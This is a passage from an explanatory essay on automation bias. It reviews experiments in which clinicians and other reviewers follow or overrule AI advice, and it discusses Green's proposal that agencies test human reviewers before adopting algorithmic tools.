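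Doctors may also follow an AI's wrong advice after reading a scan correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainee doctors breast images with misleading risk estimates. The trainees still changed the treatment plan to match the AI's wrong estimate in 19.4% of the cases they categorized correctly. A study that recorded only the categories would not have detected these errors.

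### Knee scans read with and without AI

In an experiment on knee injuries, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each checked 200 MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI program's diagnosis and once without, 14 days apart and in random order. The program was real, and so were its errors. The clinicians' accuracy was 87.2% without the program and 96.4% with it.

The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors that clinicians made with AI to automation bias. In these 132 readings, out of 8,000, a clinician who had been right without the program followed its wrong diagnosis. The percentage is high because the total number of errors fell from about 1,020 to 290 when clinicians used the program. Clinicians also corrected 833 readings with the program that they had got wrong alone.

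The published results also make it possible to work out how the clinicians did when the program was right and when it was wrong:

| Program's diagnosis | Share of readings | Clinicians right without AI | Clinicians right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.9% | 88% | 99% |
| Wrong | 9.1% | 77% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 87% | 96% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by ten percentage points, a meaningful drop but far smaller than one might expect from the mammography results. The clinicians and the program together also did better than either alone; the program by itself was right in only 90.9% of readings. One likely reason is that the clinicians saw each patient's medical history, while the program worked from the scan.

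The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all 20 denied that the AI had misled them. An organisation therefore can't find out whether its reviewers catch errors just by asking them.

### Doctors using language models

Language models can produce fluent arguments for wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six fictitious cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

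That gap probably understates how much a wrong recommendation affects a doctor who reads it, because it is an average over all six cases and, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. The comparison group received correct advice, so the trial does not show whether the doctors would have done better with no AI.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured separately how doctors responded to right and wrong advice. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an answer and its sources from a system called CORA and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When doctors were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right and CORA was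 wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time.

The doctors also judged whether CORA's sources supported its answer, a check that many professional rules call for. The check was useful, because CORA was right more often when its sources seemed to support it. But when CORA was wrong, a convincing source could mislead the doctors. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for CORA's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported it. The numbers are small, but lawyers may face the same risk when they look up a cited case and it seems to fit.

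Other trials had better results. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a preprint by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports a trial in which clinicians used a version of GPT customised for collaboration, which set out where it and the clinician disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own scored 9.9 points higher than clinicians with conventional resources. Those who formed their own opinion first scored 6.8 points higher than the conventional group, and the difference between the two orders was not statistically significant.

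*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial that found almost no benefit from giving physicians a language model. Physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The newer tool's design may explain the improvement, though the models had also improved.

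In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of a model's responses. They usually spotted it, and they made fewer errors with the model than without it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* found that students using a model did better than students alone or the model alone.

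### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

A writer could easily pick single experiments to support either view, so averages over many experiments are useful. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined results from 420 papers on generative AI. They found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, however, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

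The second figure is less certain, because it comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and because AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, with small human checks. But the figure is consistent with the same team's analysis of mostly older kinds of AI, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which found a shortfall of 0.23. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), that average combined a gain of 0.46 where people were better than the AI with a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better.

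Some arithmetic shows how a reviewer can make a good tool worse. Suppose that reviewers correct 65% of a tool's errors and wrongly overrule 5% of its right answers:

| Tool's error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Right answers overruled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 13 | 49 | 56 |
| 10% | 100 | 65 | 45 | 80 |
| 30% | 300 | 195 | 35 | 140 |

These reviewers reduce errors only if the tool is wrong more than about 7% of the time. A deployer that knows neither the tool's error rate nor how its reviewers behave can't tell whether review will remove more errors than it adds. Review may still be worthwhile if the errors it removes are more serious than the ones it adds.

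Real reviewers can overrule far more than 5% of right answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overruled right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they were right at most 64% of the time. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI. Radiologists can also give AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI model outperformed 78% of them at reading chest X-rays, but its help did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average.

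In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* has the most relevant finding for the police: it lists face matching among the tasks in which people with AI do worse than AI alone. This does not justify acting on matches without review, because a wrongful arrest does much more harm than a missed lead.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found little harm in a trial where pathologists used AI to examine lung tissue. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. Pathologists became less accurate with AI in 32 readings, and only 12 of these met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. Harm was low in large part because the AI made few errors for pathologists to adopt.

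### Telling reviewers about the tool beforehand

A pre-use assessment could improve output review if it taught reviewers when to doubt the tool. But it might only make them follow the tool more or less often, whether it is right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people using one version of the screen followed 67.8% of the AI's right advice and rejected 43.8% of its wrong advice. With another version, they followed 77.4% of the right advice and rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice. They were more willing to follow the AI with the second version but hardly any better at telling when it was right, which a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed.

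The most direct test of the effect of telling people a tool's accuracy is a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other kinds of language model. This group scored 7.6 points higher.

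The doctors received the benchmark figure and the traffic lights together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The traffic lights probably helped more, because they marked particular recommendations as doubtful, while the benchmark figure was the same for all six cases. The benchmark figure may even have misled the doctors, since the researchers had put errors into half of the recommendations. The overall score also doesn't show whether the doctors rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice, or both.

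General training and warnings are not enough to prevent automation bias. The 44 doctors in the 2025 trial had all taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. In the knee experiment, the researchers told clinicians how well the program had performed, showed them examples of its right and wrong diagnoses, and warned them not to rely on it completely. When the program was wrong, the clinicians still followed it in about 24% of the readings they had got right on their own. Neither experiment had a comparison group without this preparation, so it may still have prevented some mistakes.

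Information about where a tool fails seems more promising than an overall error rate, because reviewers can use it to decide which outputs to examine closely. A radiologist who knows that qXR wrongly flags most people who have had tuberculosis before can take extra care with those patients. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) found that operators managing a changing system performed better with an AI when its weaknesses were explained to them. Better joint performance does not necessarily mean that the operators rejected more wrong advice.

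Practice with feedback might also help. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, people received about 30 tasks in a single session, with no practice or feedback. Participants learned the right answer after each case in only ten studies.

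When people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, the person and the AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone by 0.30 standard deviations. When people got explanations without feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two by 0.31. This makes sense, because someone who never learns whether the AI was right can't learn which explanations to believe. But no study compared people who got feedback with similar people who didn't, so other differences between the studies may be responsible.

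In an experiment with a deliberately biased AI model, explanations alone also did little to help clinicians. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that their accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A good test result could make reviewers less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. *Check the box!*, another study of recruitment, found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how thoroughly they verified the AI's output.

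None of these experiments shows that a stated error rate, by itself, makes people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that earlier reviews generally recommended remedies such as training and transparency without bringing together evidence on whether those remedies work. For now, an error rate is probably more useful to the organisation, which can refuse the tool or change its cut-off, than to the person judging a single output.

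### Green's case for testing the reviewers too

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that human oversight often fails even when reviewers have real discretion. This criticism is more radical than legal scholars' usual complaint that oversight can become a rubber stamp. Of the 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies he examined, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement.

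Green argues that people generally cannot do what these policies ask of them, citing evidence from practice as well as experiments. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges, by contrast, often used their discretion to overrule algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

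Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad tool. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. Green finds this circular. If the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it. If it does, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough, and reminding judges that they have discretion does not answer that question.

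Green opposes letting algorithms decide alone. He would ban some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the algorithm. For other high-stakes uses, an agency would have to justify the tool in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the tool is reliable for the task, that staff can oversee it and that decisions improve as a result. The agency would run experiments with members of the public and then with staff like its own, and would monitor how staff used the tool after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology.

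An agency could run a basic, inexpensive test of its reviewers by asking ten officers to check 50 old files each, including ten with wrong AI outputs. At ten minutes a file, this would take about 83 hours of staff time. If the officers corrected 65 of the 100 wrong outputs, their true correction rate would probably be between about 55% and 74%, though the range would be somewhat wider if some officers were much better than others. The test would also show how often they overrule correct outputs.

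In 2021, Green found no policy that required agencies to test how well people work with an algorithm before using it. Britain's public-sector testing framework now recommends testing human safeguards, and its bank supervisor expects banks to analyse cases where staff overrode a model, but neither is binding.

Newer experiments make his view of reviewers look somewhat too pessimistic. Clinicians in the knee experiment made the right diagnosis in 67% of the readings where the program was wrong, and CORA's users kept their right answers about 65% of the time when wrong advice contradicted them. But his proposal does not depend on reviewers always failing. In the mammography study, inexperienced radiologists were right only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Results vary so much that an agency can't assume its own reviewers will do well.

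### How far the experiments apply to real work

One objection to Green is that laboratory tasks differ from practice. The researchers made 30% of the later suggestions wrong in the mammography study and half of the recommendations wrong in both trials by Qazi's team. A tool that a hospital has properly tested should err less often. Participants also can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. Berger and colleagues add that the experiments rarely let people learn and so may underestimate what people could do with experience.

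Catching AI errors can also be harder in real work than in experiments. According to the editorial published with the study of biased AI, time pressure is likely to compound automation bias. Many reviewers also get no feedback. A recruiter, for example, never finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. Participants in experiments usually see every case, whereas a nurse who only answers sepsis alerts never sees the patients the model missed. The objection is therefore a good reason to test reviewers in their own workplace, which Green's plan for continued monitoring would partly do, but not to assume that they perform better there.

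Reviewers may also have information that the tool lacks. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect and abuse. The knee clinicians' access to medical histories may have given them a similar advantage. The 2026 meta-analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work, although the finding was exploratory. A department would probably benefit more from a reviewer who checks particular facts missing from the tool's data than from one who rereads the same data to judge whether the score seems right.

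Human review also has purposes that accuracy experiments do not measure. A person who has lost a benefit may want an official to listen to an objection, correct a wrong record and explain the decision. Someone also has to be accountable for the decision. Green replies that review often puts the blame on the wrong person. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work. But the department's leaders had chosen to use the software, which the chief had said was wrong 96% of the time.

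A right to challenge a decision before a human is worth having even if reviewers catch few of the tool's errors. But that right can't justify failing to test the tool, just as the officers' checks didn't justify it in Bridges.
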